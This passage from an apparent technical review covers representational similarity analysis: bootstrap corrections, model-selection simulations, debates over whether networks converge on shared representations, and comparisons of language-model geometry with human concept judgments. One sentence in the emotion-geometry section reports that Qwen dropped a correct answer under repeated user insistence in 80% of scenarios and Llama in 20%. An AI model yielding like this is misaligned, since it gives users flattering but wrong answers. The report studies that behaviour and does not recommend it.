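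Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when tests ignore the variation between conditions. They created two models that were equally accurate over 1,000 conditions, then simulated experiments on smaller samples of those conditions. Tests that considered only the variation between participants should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but the rate grew with the number of participants and reached 60% at 40 participants. One model usually does slightly better on the sampled conditions by luck, and adding participants makes that difference easier to detect.

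Their solution starts from the bootstrap, which draws new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected to estimate how much a result would vary. Some conditions then appear more than once in a sample. The analysis leaves out the distance between two copies of the same condition, because that distance is zero in every RDM and would raise all the scores.

Resampling participants and conditions together overestimates the variance. Let *P* be the variance due to the choice of participants, *C* the variance due to the choice of conditions, and *E* the variance due to measurement noise and to interactions between the two. The correct total is *P* + *C* + *E*, but with large samples the bootstraps give approximately:

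| What the bootstrap resamples | Variance it estimates | If *P* = 1, *C* = 4, *E* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | *P* + *E* | 3 |
| Conditions | *C* + *E* | 6 |
| Both | *P* + *C* + 3*E* | 11 |

The corrected two-factor bootstrap doubles the sum of the first two estimates and subtracts the third. In the example, this gives 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which is the correct total. Without the correction, the test is too cautious and misses real differences between models.

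To validate the method, Schütt and colleagues generated artificial fMRI data from one layer of AlexNet, an early deep image network, and tested 12 stages of the network as models of the data. Each simulated participant had a different random set of voxels, and each experiment used a random set of photographs. They ran 300,000 simulations in total, varying the number of participants from 5 to 80 and the number of photographs from 10 to 160.

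The corrected bootstrap estimated the variance accurately with at least 20 participants and 40 conditions. A wrong model significantly beat the true one in 0.3% of simulations, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. Schütt and colleagues warn that the rate would be higher if the competing models were more similar.

They also took small samples from real recordings and treated the full dataset as the truth. For recordings from mouse visual cortex, the corrected bootstrap remained accurate with 40 or more images and was slightly too cautious with fewer. Their human fMRI dataset had only five participants, too few to resample, so they used it to test generalization only to new images.

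### Training seeds and models in place of participants

Schütt and colleagues point out that the triple counting of noise occurs in any experiment where two factors jointly determine the result. The method should therefore work for networks, with training seeds as one factor and conditions as the other, although they did not validate it for this case.

To compare two architectures, a researcher could train 20 copies of each from different seeds and pair each copy of the first with a different copy of the second, which keeps the pairs independent. Each pair gives one correlation and is treated as one participant in the analysis. The researcher then resamples both pairs and conditions, so the conclusion applies to new training runs and new concepts.

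Agreement between seeds also provides a ceiling for agreement between architectures. Suppose that, for each of two architectures, copies trained from different seeds correlate at 0.6. If the architectures shared one underlying geometry and each seed added its own independent deviation, copies of different architectures would also correlate at about 0.6. A correlation of 0.4 between architectures would then be two thirds of the ceiling.

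A large language model often has only one trained copy. The researcher can still resample the conditions, but the conclusion then applies only to that model. Using different released models as "participants" allows a broader claim, but they aren't a random sample. Three sizes of one model family may share most of their training data, so counting them as independent exaggerates the evidence, and resampling whole families is safer.

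### Whether the better score picks the right model

Even a careful comparison can favor the wrong model if the method doesn't suit how the data were generated. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RSA with regression, which predicts a response directly as a weighted sum of a model's features. Each simulation used a model with 20 features to generate a response to 200 stimuli. A rival model replaced five of those features with others that were correlated with the remaining 15. Across 1,000 simulations, they recorded how often each method ranked the true model above the rival.

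| Source of the simulated response | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Main axis of the geometry | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Main axis, through an S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

Regression was significantly better than Spearman-based RSA in the first row, and both versions of RSA were significantly better than regression in the third. The other differences from regression were not significant, although RSA was more accurate than regression in the second row's setting when the task was harder. With 100 stimuli, for instance, Pearson-based RSA was right 95.6% of the time and regression 87.3%.

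RSA used correlation distance in these results, as did the geometry that generated the responses in the last two rows. This match probably helped RSA, because Pearson-based RSA fell to 85.4% and 83.4% with Euclidean distance. RSA was also more sensitive than regression to correlations among features that had no effect on the response. When Gao and colleagues raised these correlations, Pearson-based RSA fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression barely changed.

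In simulated fMRI data with three runs, RSA was more accurate with crossnobis distances (66.5%) than with plain squared Euclidean distances (59.8%) when noise was correlated between voxels. When the noise was independent, the two were about equally accurate.

A higher correlation didn't always make the choice of model more accurate. Fitting feature weights to low-noise fMRI data raised the true model's correlation on new stimuli from 0.367 to 0.616, but also raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585. In noisier data with correlated noise, fitting the weights reduced correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%. RSA can still identify the better model when correlations are very low. With high, independent noise and no fitting, the true model's correlation averaged 0.039 and its rival's 0.036, yet RSA chose correctly 75% of the time.

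### How few conditions are too few

The number of possible labelings limits how small a p-value a permutation test can give:

| Conditions | Distances | Labelings | Smallest possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

A test that permutes condition labels cannot give a significant result at the 5% level with only three conditions. With four, the result can be significant only if the correct labeling fits better than every other labeling. Nili and colleagues set the minimum for this test at seven conditions, and their software requires 20. Schütt and colleagues say that models with adjustable parameters need at least six conditions, because testing them on new conditions means splitting the set into halves of at least three.

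Choosing between models requires more conditions than detecting a relationship. Gao and colleagues compared methods using the time people took to recognize each of 4,026 English words. This time depends strongly on how common the word is. All the methods ranked a model based on word frequency higher than one based on emotional associations. In random subsets of 50 words, regression still ranked the frequency model higher 99.0% of the time, but Pearson-based RSA with correlation distance did so only 72.8% of the time. With 500 words, this RSA method reached 99.0%.

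The 55 street scenes were enough to show that every image model fell well short of the noise ceiling, but not to rank the models. Tan and Deng tested nine comparisons between models by resampling scenes, and only two were significant. The 95% interval for DINOv2 ViT-B ran from 0.064 to 0.134, which includes the scores of seven of the other 16 descriptions. If the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of scenes, halving it would take about 220 scenes.

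## What comparisons between networks have found

Separately trained networks often arrange the same inputs in similar ways, as Laakso and Cottrell found with color samples in 1998. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

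The hypothesis is that different networks have similar representations and that more capable networks have more similar ones. A high similarity score supports only the first claim. Supporting the second requires evidence that scores rise with capability for reasons other than the networks' size.

### Neighbors in image and language models

The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. An image network processed each image and a language model processed its caption. For each image-caption pair, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbors in each network and calculated the share of neighbors that appeared in both lists. The average share would be 1 if the two lists always matched and about 0.01 if the networks were unrelated. The average share rose with the language model's performance, while CKA showed only a weak trend.

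In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap persists in larger collections. They kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbors among up to 15 million others. For the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbors may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. A large collection may contain several reasonable matches, so the two networks can have different nearest neighbors for the same item. The image network might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the caption with one about the same model of car in a different pose.

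When two networks both processed images, or both processed text, their overlap stayed stable as the collection grew, so a larger collection doesn't lower the score for every pair. The overlap between image and language models was also stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. An overlap of 0.008 is far above chance, but they argue that identical representations would match at every level of detail.

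The link between capability and overlap was also weaker than in the original study. Among recent language models, the overlap with image networks stopped rising as the models improved. When the neighbors were drawn from a million items, stronger language models had a much smaller advantage.

One network receives pixels and the other receives words, so identical inputs can't explain their agreement. The inputs do share broad content, though, because each caption describes its image. Unequal signal strength probably matters less here because the analysis scales every activation vector to length 1, but this scaling doesn't fully remove the effect in an anisotropic layer.

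### Does the whole geometry converge?

Gröger and colleagues found that some of the apparent convergence comes from network size. Wider networks have a higher CKA by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to search. The neighbor overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbors and *n* items, so it doesn't depend on width.

To correct for size, Gröger and colleagues set any score below a high percentile of the scores from shuffled data to zero and rescaled the others so that a perfect match still scored 1. After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Image and language models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match. The group therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are neighbors.

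Later work disputes both parts of this conclusion. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can by itself remove the growth in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. Koepke and colleagues question whether the remaining agreement is local, because ten neighbors among about a thousand items capture only coarse categories.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks converge on the links that connect the whole set of items, as well as on which items are neighbors. The convergence weakened as the test required distances to match more closely, both between neighbors and across the whole set. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared pattern of relations than for the shared distances that would make two RDMs match closely.

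*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what they are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between activations can't settle this. For instance, if an activation pattern appears for both dogs and wolves, correlation alone doesn't show whether it represents dogs, wolves or something they have in common.

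Another possibility is that similar architectures and inputs produce most of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, but only 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that the agreement remaining after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics.

These two scores don't establish that conclusion. The similarity between untrained models might come from surface features of the text, and the similarity between trained models from its meaning, in which case training would have replaced one kind of similarity with another. A more direct test would correlate the trained models' RDMs while controlling for the RDMs of untrained models given the same inputs.

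### Emotion concepts in small language models

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, a single-author preprint, Jeong (2026) applied RSA to twelve language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were a base version and an instruct version, which had received further training, from each of six families. The 21 conditions were 20 emotions, such as afraid, grateful and gloomy, and a neutral category.

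Jeong gave every model the same short passages, which described each emotion in the third person. The activations at the last token of each passage were averaged for each emotion, and the mean of the 21 averages was subtracted from each. Jeong then built each model's RDM from the cosines between the resulting vectors and compared the RDMs using Spearman correlation.

| Models compared | Correlation between RDMs |
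|---|---|
| Base and instruct versions within each of five families | 0.918 to 0.985 |
| Instruct versions of different families, among the same five | 0.742 to 0.919 |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct with those five instruct models | 0.527 to 0.625 |
| Gemma-3 1B base with the other eleven models | 0.171 to 0.252 |

The five families were Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Mistral 7B and two generations of Llama. The two Llama generations agreed most closely, although one model was 2.7 times as large as the other.

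The emotion RDMs of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 correlated at 0.813, but the two models behaved differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct answer in 80% of the scenarios and Llama in 20%. Llama was also better at following format instructions. Jeong concludes that these differences don't come from the emotion geometry. However, this is only one pair of models, and neither test involved emotion, so there was little reason to expect the differences to appear in the RDMs.

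### How the emotion study chose its layers

For each model, Jeong chose the layer with the lowest mean cosine between the 21 centered vectors, reasoning that the emotions were most separated there. The search didn't use the other models' activations, so it didn't directly select for agreement between models.

But the mean cosine is a poor measure of separation after centering. If *u*ᵢ is the centered vector for emotion *i*, scaled to length 1, the mean cosine over all pairs is

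(‖∑*u*ᵢ‖² − 21) / (21 × 20).

The lowest possible mean is −0.05. Centered vectors add up to zero. If they all have the same length, they still add up to zero after scaling, so the mean is exactly −0.05 however the emotions are arranged. The rule therefore tends to favor layers where the emotions have similar signal strength. This may limit distortion from unequal strength, but it doesn't identify the layer that best distinguishes the emotions.

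### Why rescaling the RDM doesn't help Gemma

Gemma-3 1B base had an anisotropy of 0.997, measured on twenty neutral sentences. Jeong first tried to correct for this by subtracting a constant from every entry of the model's RDM and dividing by the entries' standard deviation. This couldn't change the result, because neither operation affects a Spearman or Pearson correlation.

Rescaling the cosines, even nonlinearly, would not change the Spearman correlation if it preserved their order. An effective correction would have to change the activation patterns themselves, for example by removing their dominant directions, before the cosines are computed. Jeong instead recommends reporting anisotropy next to each correlation and treating the correlation as unreliable when anisotropy is above about 0.95. This is only a rough guide, because Gemma's instruct version had an anisotropy of 0.982 and still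 correlated at 0.53 or more with the five other instruct models.

Jeong attributes the base model's low correlations to noise, but the model's geometry might really be different. Noise spread evenly over the layer's 1,152 units would have given the cosines a standard deviation of only about 0.03, but their actual standard deviation was 0.333. A few directions therefore seem to dominate Gemma's patterns, even after centering removed the part that all 21 patterns shared.

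Numerical error could still be responsible, since Gemma's deeper layers produced invalid numbers in the 16-bit format the study used. Repeating the analysis at higher precision would test this. Comparing RDMs from two halves of the passages would show whether its geometry is at least reproducible.

### Changing the extraction method or precision

Jeong also measured emotions while two of the models generated text. The table shows correlations between RDMs from the same model under different procedures:

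| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or generating text, both at 16-bit precision | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight details of the generation procedure | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision while generating | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16-bit or generating at 8-bit precision | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight details included the number of prompts and samples, the token position, the layer and the baseline. Jeong changed them all together, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. One version used 50 samples per emotion, while the other apparently used a single prompt and a single sample, so much of the disagreement in that row could be sampling noise. (The text and a figure caption disagree about the second version's precision. Only the caption's answer, 16-bit, is consistent with the table.)

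For Mistral, the RDM from reading matched the RDM from 8-bit generation more closely than the one from 16-bit generation, even though the procedures for reading and 8-bit generation differed more. Without an estimate of each RDM's reliability, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is real.

The RDMs of different models reading the same passages agreed much more closely than the RDMs of a single model when reading and when generating. The RDMs therefore depend heavily on the procedure, and some of the agreement between models may come from the particular passages. If the passages about "gloomy" and "sad" happen to use similar words or have similar endings, all the models could place those emotions close together. Using the same passages also gives the RDMs similar sampling errors, which can raise the correlation between them.

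Jeong reports no control based on untrained networks or surface features of the text. A simple test would be to give each model a different set of passages and check whether the correlations stay high. A control that used only the strength of each emotion's pattern would show whether the models agree partly because the same emotions produce strong patterns in all of them.

Even if the agreement survived these controls, it could have several causes. Jeong suggests that this geometry may come from training to predict text, from overlapping training data, or from the way human language describes emotions. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

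### Directions between concepts

Two networks can also be compared by the direction from one concept to another. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, tested whether the difference between dog and cat points the same way in different networks. They compared 25 image networks and 19 language models as follows:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then reduce each network's patterns to 500 principal components.
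2. Rescale the components so that the patterns vary equally in every direction. (Noise whitening equalizes the noise instead.)
3. Use 10,000 concepts to find the rotation that best aligns the two networks.
4. For pairs of other concepts, subtract one pattern from the other in each network and take the cosine between the two differences.

They applied the same procedure to individual images and captions:

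| Networks compared | Concepts | Individual images or captions |
|---|---|---|
| Two image networks | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| An image network and a language model | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Shang and colleagues suggest that the scores are higher for concepts than for individual inputs because each input combines several concepts and so reflects the shared geometry less clearly. Averaging many inputs also reduces noise, which would raise the scores even if this explanation were wrong.

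The cosine between two networks' patterns for the same concept was lower, at 0.41 for two image networks, 0.36 for two language models and 0.25 for an image network and a language model. Shang and colleagues take this to mean that networks share directions rather than positions. However, they added each network's mean pattern back before calculating these cosines. The mean cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another, so much of the gap may come from differences between the networks' mean patterns.

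Shang and colleagues call the alignment rigid because it allows only rotations and reflections. But the rescaling in step 2 turns any invertible linear change to the 500 components into a rotation, which step 3 then removes. The score therefore behaves much like a mean canonical correlation, and two networks could score 1 even if their original RDMs were quite different. Testing on new concepts does prevent the automatic perfect score that CCA gives when there are too few conditions.

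Untrained networks scored near zero on individual images and captions, so architecture and shared inputs alone don't explain the results for trained networks. This is stronger evidence against those explanations than anything in the emotion study. Trained networks could still score higher because they learn to represent the same surface features, but the comparison between image and language models makes this less likely, since the two kinds receive different inputs.

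Unequal signal strength is also an unlikely explanation. Strong concepts can dominate the differences, but if the directions were unrelated, the cosines would still average near zero after a rotation fitted to other concepts.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Some image networks, such as CLIP, learned from captions, so their agreement with language models might come from that text. Shang and colleagues checked this with DINO, which didn't learn from captions. On individual images and captions, it scored 0.306 with Llama 3 8B, almost the same as CLIP's 0.311. The language models' training data still overlapped heavily. The test concepts may also have been closely related to those used to find the rotation, because Shang and colleagues divided concepts at random rather than keeping related ones together.

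These results are compatible with the findings on neighbor overlap. Shang and colleagues didn't measure neighbor overlap or CKA, and two networks can have similar general directions between concepts but different nearest neighbors for individual items.

### Comparing predictions instead of activations

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared language models by their predictions as well as their activations. After reading a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For two texts with next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, the Fisher–Rao distance is

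2 arccos ∑√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ).

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after one text, and 0.9 and 0.1 after another, the distance between the two predictions is 0.93. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and *π* for predictions with no possible token in common. Each model's distances involve only its own predictions, so researchers can use RDMs to compare models with different vocabularies.

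Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the RDMs of predictions had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.88, but the RDMs of activations correlated at 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. The models included transformers and two other kinds of architecture, so the agreement didn't depend on a single design.

Picozzi tested several simpler explanations for the agreement in predictions:

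| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens | Predict the first byte of the remaining text instead of a token | Models with different tokenizers correlated at 0.91 |
| Short word sequences that are common in the training text | Control for predictions based on how often such sequences occur | At least 98% of the agreement remained |
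| Similar spelling in the input texts | Control for distances based on spelling | At least 98% of the agreement remained |

These controls address shared inputs more directly than those in the other studies, but they apply to predictions rather than to the activation RDMs.

The predictability of each text could have an effect similar to that of signal strength, which has no exact counterpart here because the square roots of a model's probabilities always form a vector of length 1. Confident predictions of different tokens are far apart, while uncertain predictions that spread probability over the same tokens are close together. Two models could agree partly because the same texts are predictable for both. An RDM based only on the uncertainty of each prediction would show how much this contributes to their agreement.

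Some agreement between the models' predictions is expected because they all learned to predict text. Picozzi proves that prediction errors limit how much the RDMs of two models' predictions can differ. For some pairs of models with the same tokenizer, this limit guaranteed correlations of at least 0.61 to 0.67, and the observed correlations were 0.76 to 0.83. Activations have no such guarantee because networks with identical outputs can have different hidden geometries.

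Picozzi created eight pairs of artificial languages to test the effect of training data. The two languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and were equally predictable overall, but had different rules for which token comes next. The geometry of the models' predictions depended on which language they learned and was nearly the same across three architectures. This is good evidence that training data can produce shared geometry, at least in predictions.

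Picozzi also compared the activations of two language models with those of an image network trained without language. The RDMs had a modest correlation of 0.39, and 84% of this association remained after controlling for how often words appeared together in text, so word co-occurrence probably doesn't explain most of the agreement.

### When theory predicts alignment

*Contravariance Theory* proves that under certain conditions two networks must align. Its central idea is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them are more likely to be similar. The theory distinguishes two kinds of alignment:

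- **Weak alignment** means that a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's activations into the other's without merging any distinct activation patterns.
- **Strong alignment** means that individual units match, apart from their order and, for some types of unit, their scale.

The first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers, the units used for the task in the earlier layer must match one to one. Many networks contain units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged, so their output has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove this kink, so if the networks are still weakly aligned in the next layer, their kinks must occur for the same inputs, which forces the units to match.

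At least *m*/*d* of the units match, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number of them that a network with the same overall design can use to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80% must match. If the task requires only 10, the theorem guarantees only that at least 10% match.

A second group of theorems covers pairs of networks that use no more units than a sufficiently hard task requires. If two such networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer, so the first theorem applies to all layers. *Contravariance Theory* also gives approximate versions of its results, because real networks almost never align exactly.

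Even strong alignment doesn't guarantee similar RDMs, because units that match one to one can have different scales. Suppose that in one network, the difference between dog and cat is (1, 0) and the difference between dog and car is (0, 2). If a second network has the same activations except that the first unit's are 10 times as large, the differences become (10, 0) and (0, 2). Dog is then closer to cat in the first network and closer to car in the second.

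The theorems are also hard to apply to current language models. They assume that each layer combines its inputs linearly and then transforms every unit separately, but language models include other operations, such as attention between tokens. Large models may also have many more units than their tasks require, which would make the guaranteed share of matching units small. To apply the first theorem, researchers would need to estimate how many units a task requires and how closely two networks' activations match.

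## Comparing networks with human concepts

Comparisons between networks use activations from both, but the human data are usually judgments, which researchers have to turn into an RDM. For the network, they can either use its activations or collect judgments from it on the same task that people did. A network can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on the other.

### From human judgments to an RDM

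Ratings of how different two items are, such as a dog and a truck, fill an RDM directly, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, which form 64,620 pairs, most with only one or two human ratings. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 5.

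In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, so no rating scale is needed. Choosing the truck from dog, cat and truck means that the person judged dog and cat to be the most similar pair. Much recent work uses judgments of THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. More than 12,000 people gave 4.7 million judgments online, which cover less than half a percent of the over one billion possible triplets.

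A statistical model fills in the rest. The method in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), called SPoSE, gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and many near zero. The inner product *s*ᵢⱼ of two lists measures how similar objects *i* and *j* are. The probability that people group *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is then

exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)).

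If *s* is 3 for dog and cat and 1 for the other two pairs, people should choose the truck 79% of the time. SPoSE adjusts the lists until these probabilities fit the judgments. With all 4.7 million judgments, it produces 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists their labels, including "animal-related", "red" and "long or thin".

To build an RDM, one can average the probability of grouping *i* and *j* over every possible third object and subtract the result from 1. These distances depend on which objects are in the set. Dog and cat are more likely to be grouped together when the other objects are vehicles and furniture than when they are other mammals.

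In the third method, people rate each concept separately on a set of features, such as how strongly it involves movement or emotion. The ratings give each concept a pattern with one number per feature, and the distances between these patterns are calculated as they are for activations. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people rate 766 Mandarin words on ten features. This takes 7,660 ratings per person, whereas rating every pair of words would take 292,995. However, the researcher chooses the features, so a difference between concepts that none of the features captures can't affect the RDM.

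The instructions given to participants also matter. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) asked separate groups to judge triplets of the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where they are usually found, and built a model of the objects from each group's judgments.

### How far people agree

Disagreement between people limits how well any model can predict their choices. In one THINGS experiment, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, predicted each person's choice from the majority choice of the others and were right 67.8% of the time. This accuracy serves as the noise ceiling. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, so a model with 60% accuracy would be about 77% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

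The limit is different if the model has to match the majority rather than individuals. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser et al., 2025) used a task in which people see an anchor word and choose which of two other words is closer in meaning. At least 17 people judged each triplet, and on average they agreed with the majority 82% of the time. A model that scores 0.82 does as well as a typical person, but one that always chose the majority's answer would score 1.

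### Activations and prompted answers

Linhardt and colleagues compared 32 language models with people on these triplets, and for many of the models they made both comparisons. To get a choice from activations, they took whichever word had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. To get a choice from behavior, they put the question to the model in a prompt. The table shows how often each kind of choice matched the human majority, where guessing would score 0.5:

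| Model | Activations, base version | Activations, instruct version | Prompted answers, instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

In the smallest models, the activations matched people about as well as in the largest, but the answers were no better than guesses. Linhardt and colleagues note that badly formatted answers don't fully explain this. The activation scores come from each model's best layer, which gives them an advantage. But with 2,539 triplets, taking the best of 100 layers would raise the score from guessing by only about 0.03, far less than the gap between activation and answer scores in the small models.

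A model's score on prompted answers therefore doesn't show whether its activation geometry is human-like. A model might score well because it learned from text what people say about dogs and cats, even if its activation patterns for the two aren't close together.

Still, there are good reasons to use prompted answers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no general rule for which part of a model to compare with people, and that giving people and models similar tests makes the comparison fairer. Prompting also works for commercial models whose activations are not public.

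### Which language models answer most like people

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 objects from THINGS and asked each model about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?" They placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances fit the answers. By a standard formula, this requires at least *nd* log₂ *n* answers for *n* objects in *d* dimensions, or 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 here.

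They rotated and scaled each model's space to fit the human one from THINGS, and measured alignment as the share of the human variance that it then explained. A regression on all the models' properties showed which of them predicted alignment once the others were held constant:

| Property of the model | On its own | With the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Higher alignment | +0.13 |
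| Width of the feed-forward layers | *r* = 0.40 | +0.049 |
| Width of the embeddings | *r* = 0.54 | +0.048 |
| Maximum length of input | *r* = 0.35 | +0.042 |
| Number of attention heads | *r* = 0.52 | −0.045 |
| Training on images | No effect | −0.102 |
| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | Not significant |

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, including when Studdiford and colleagues repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words. The paper's abstract also lists attention head width among the strongest predictors, but head width was not significant in the regression.

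Instruction tuning could raise the score without changing how a model represents concepts, because a model that follows instructions gives fewer random answers. The activations in *Cat, Rat, Meow* suggest that this happens, but that tuning can also change the representations. Tuning brought Qwen's activations much closer to human judgments, but Llama's hardly changed.

Two reference scores also suggest that general ability isn't enough for close alignment with human concepts. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, was notably well aligned even though it can't answer questions. Much of the human geometry of common objects may therefore be recoverable from simple patterns of word use.

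The study was correlational, and the properties of models tend to change together as developers improve them. Few of the models had been trained on images, so the negative effect of image training is uncertain. The test also gave these models only words, whereas people had judged photographs.

### A model's answers and its own activations

How much do a model's answers show about its activations? Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this without any human data. They collected over 17.5 million trials from eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks:

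- **Forced choice.** The model sees a cue word and 16 candidates and picks the two most related to the cue. Over 313 trials, every other word in the vocabulary appears once as a candidate.
- **Free association.** The model sees only the cue and produces five related words. Each cue appears 126 times.

Both tasks yield about 630 responses per cue. Two cues count as similar if they attract similar responses, so "dog" and "wolf" would be close if the model tends to pick the same words for both. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated these similarities with the cosines between the words' activation patterns, after subtracting the mean pattern. They did the same for three other sources of similarity and averaged the results over all models, layers and ways of extracting the activations:

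| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice did better than free association, probably because it makes the model compare the cue with every other word. Free-association responses are spread over an open vocabulary, so most pairs of cues share few responses and their similarity is hard to estimate. Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that whether behavior reveals internal structure depends on the task.

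Even so, the activations of other models predicted a model's geometry much better than its own answers did. Adding the model's answers to the other three sources raised the variance explained on held-out words only from 0.569 to 0.587. The answers therefore contain only a little information specific to the model.

The match also depended on how the researchers extracted the activations. Forced choices correlated at 0.35 with activations averaged over 50 natural sentences and at 0.43 to 0.46 with activations from a single fixed prompt. The match was best about 72% of the way through the network with natural sentences and about 30% of the way through with the fixed prompts. The match was also weaker for less frequent words, whose activation patterns may differ in strength or reliability.

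These results make it risky to treat a comparison of answers as a comparison of activations. With a correlation of 0.43, two models could match human answers equally well and still have quite different activation geometry.

### Objects, rocks and models that can see

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2024) applied the THINGS procedure to models, collecting 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about the same 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which processes only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also processes images.

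SPoSE summarized each model's judgments in 66 dimensions, most of which were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The resulting spaces aligned strongly with the human one and matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces or places. According to the news agency Xinhua (2025), models that process images made choices more consistent with people's than text-only models did.

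These dimensions come from the models' answers, so the study doesn't show that the models' activations have the same structure. The fact that the dimensions are interpretable is also weaker evidence than the match itself, because SPoSE allows only sparse, non-negative numbers, which favors dimensions that each describe one group of objects.

Sanders and colleagues asked several vision-language models to rate the similarity of every pair of rock photographs. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space so that their distances follow the order of the ratings, to build an eight-dimensional space for each model. They then rotated and stretched it to fit a space built from human ratings. The table shows how well the positions correlated along four of the eight human dimensions:

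| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Using ten dimensions instead of eight raised GPT-4o's correlation for hue from 0.32 to 0.80. Extra dimensions always make fitting easier, but an unrestricted regression on ten random dimensions would reach a correlation of only about √(10/360) = 0.17. GPT-4o's ratings therefore reflected hue, but less strongly than human ratings did.

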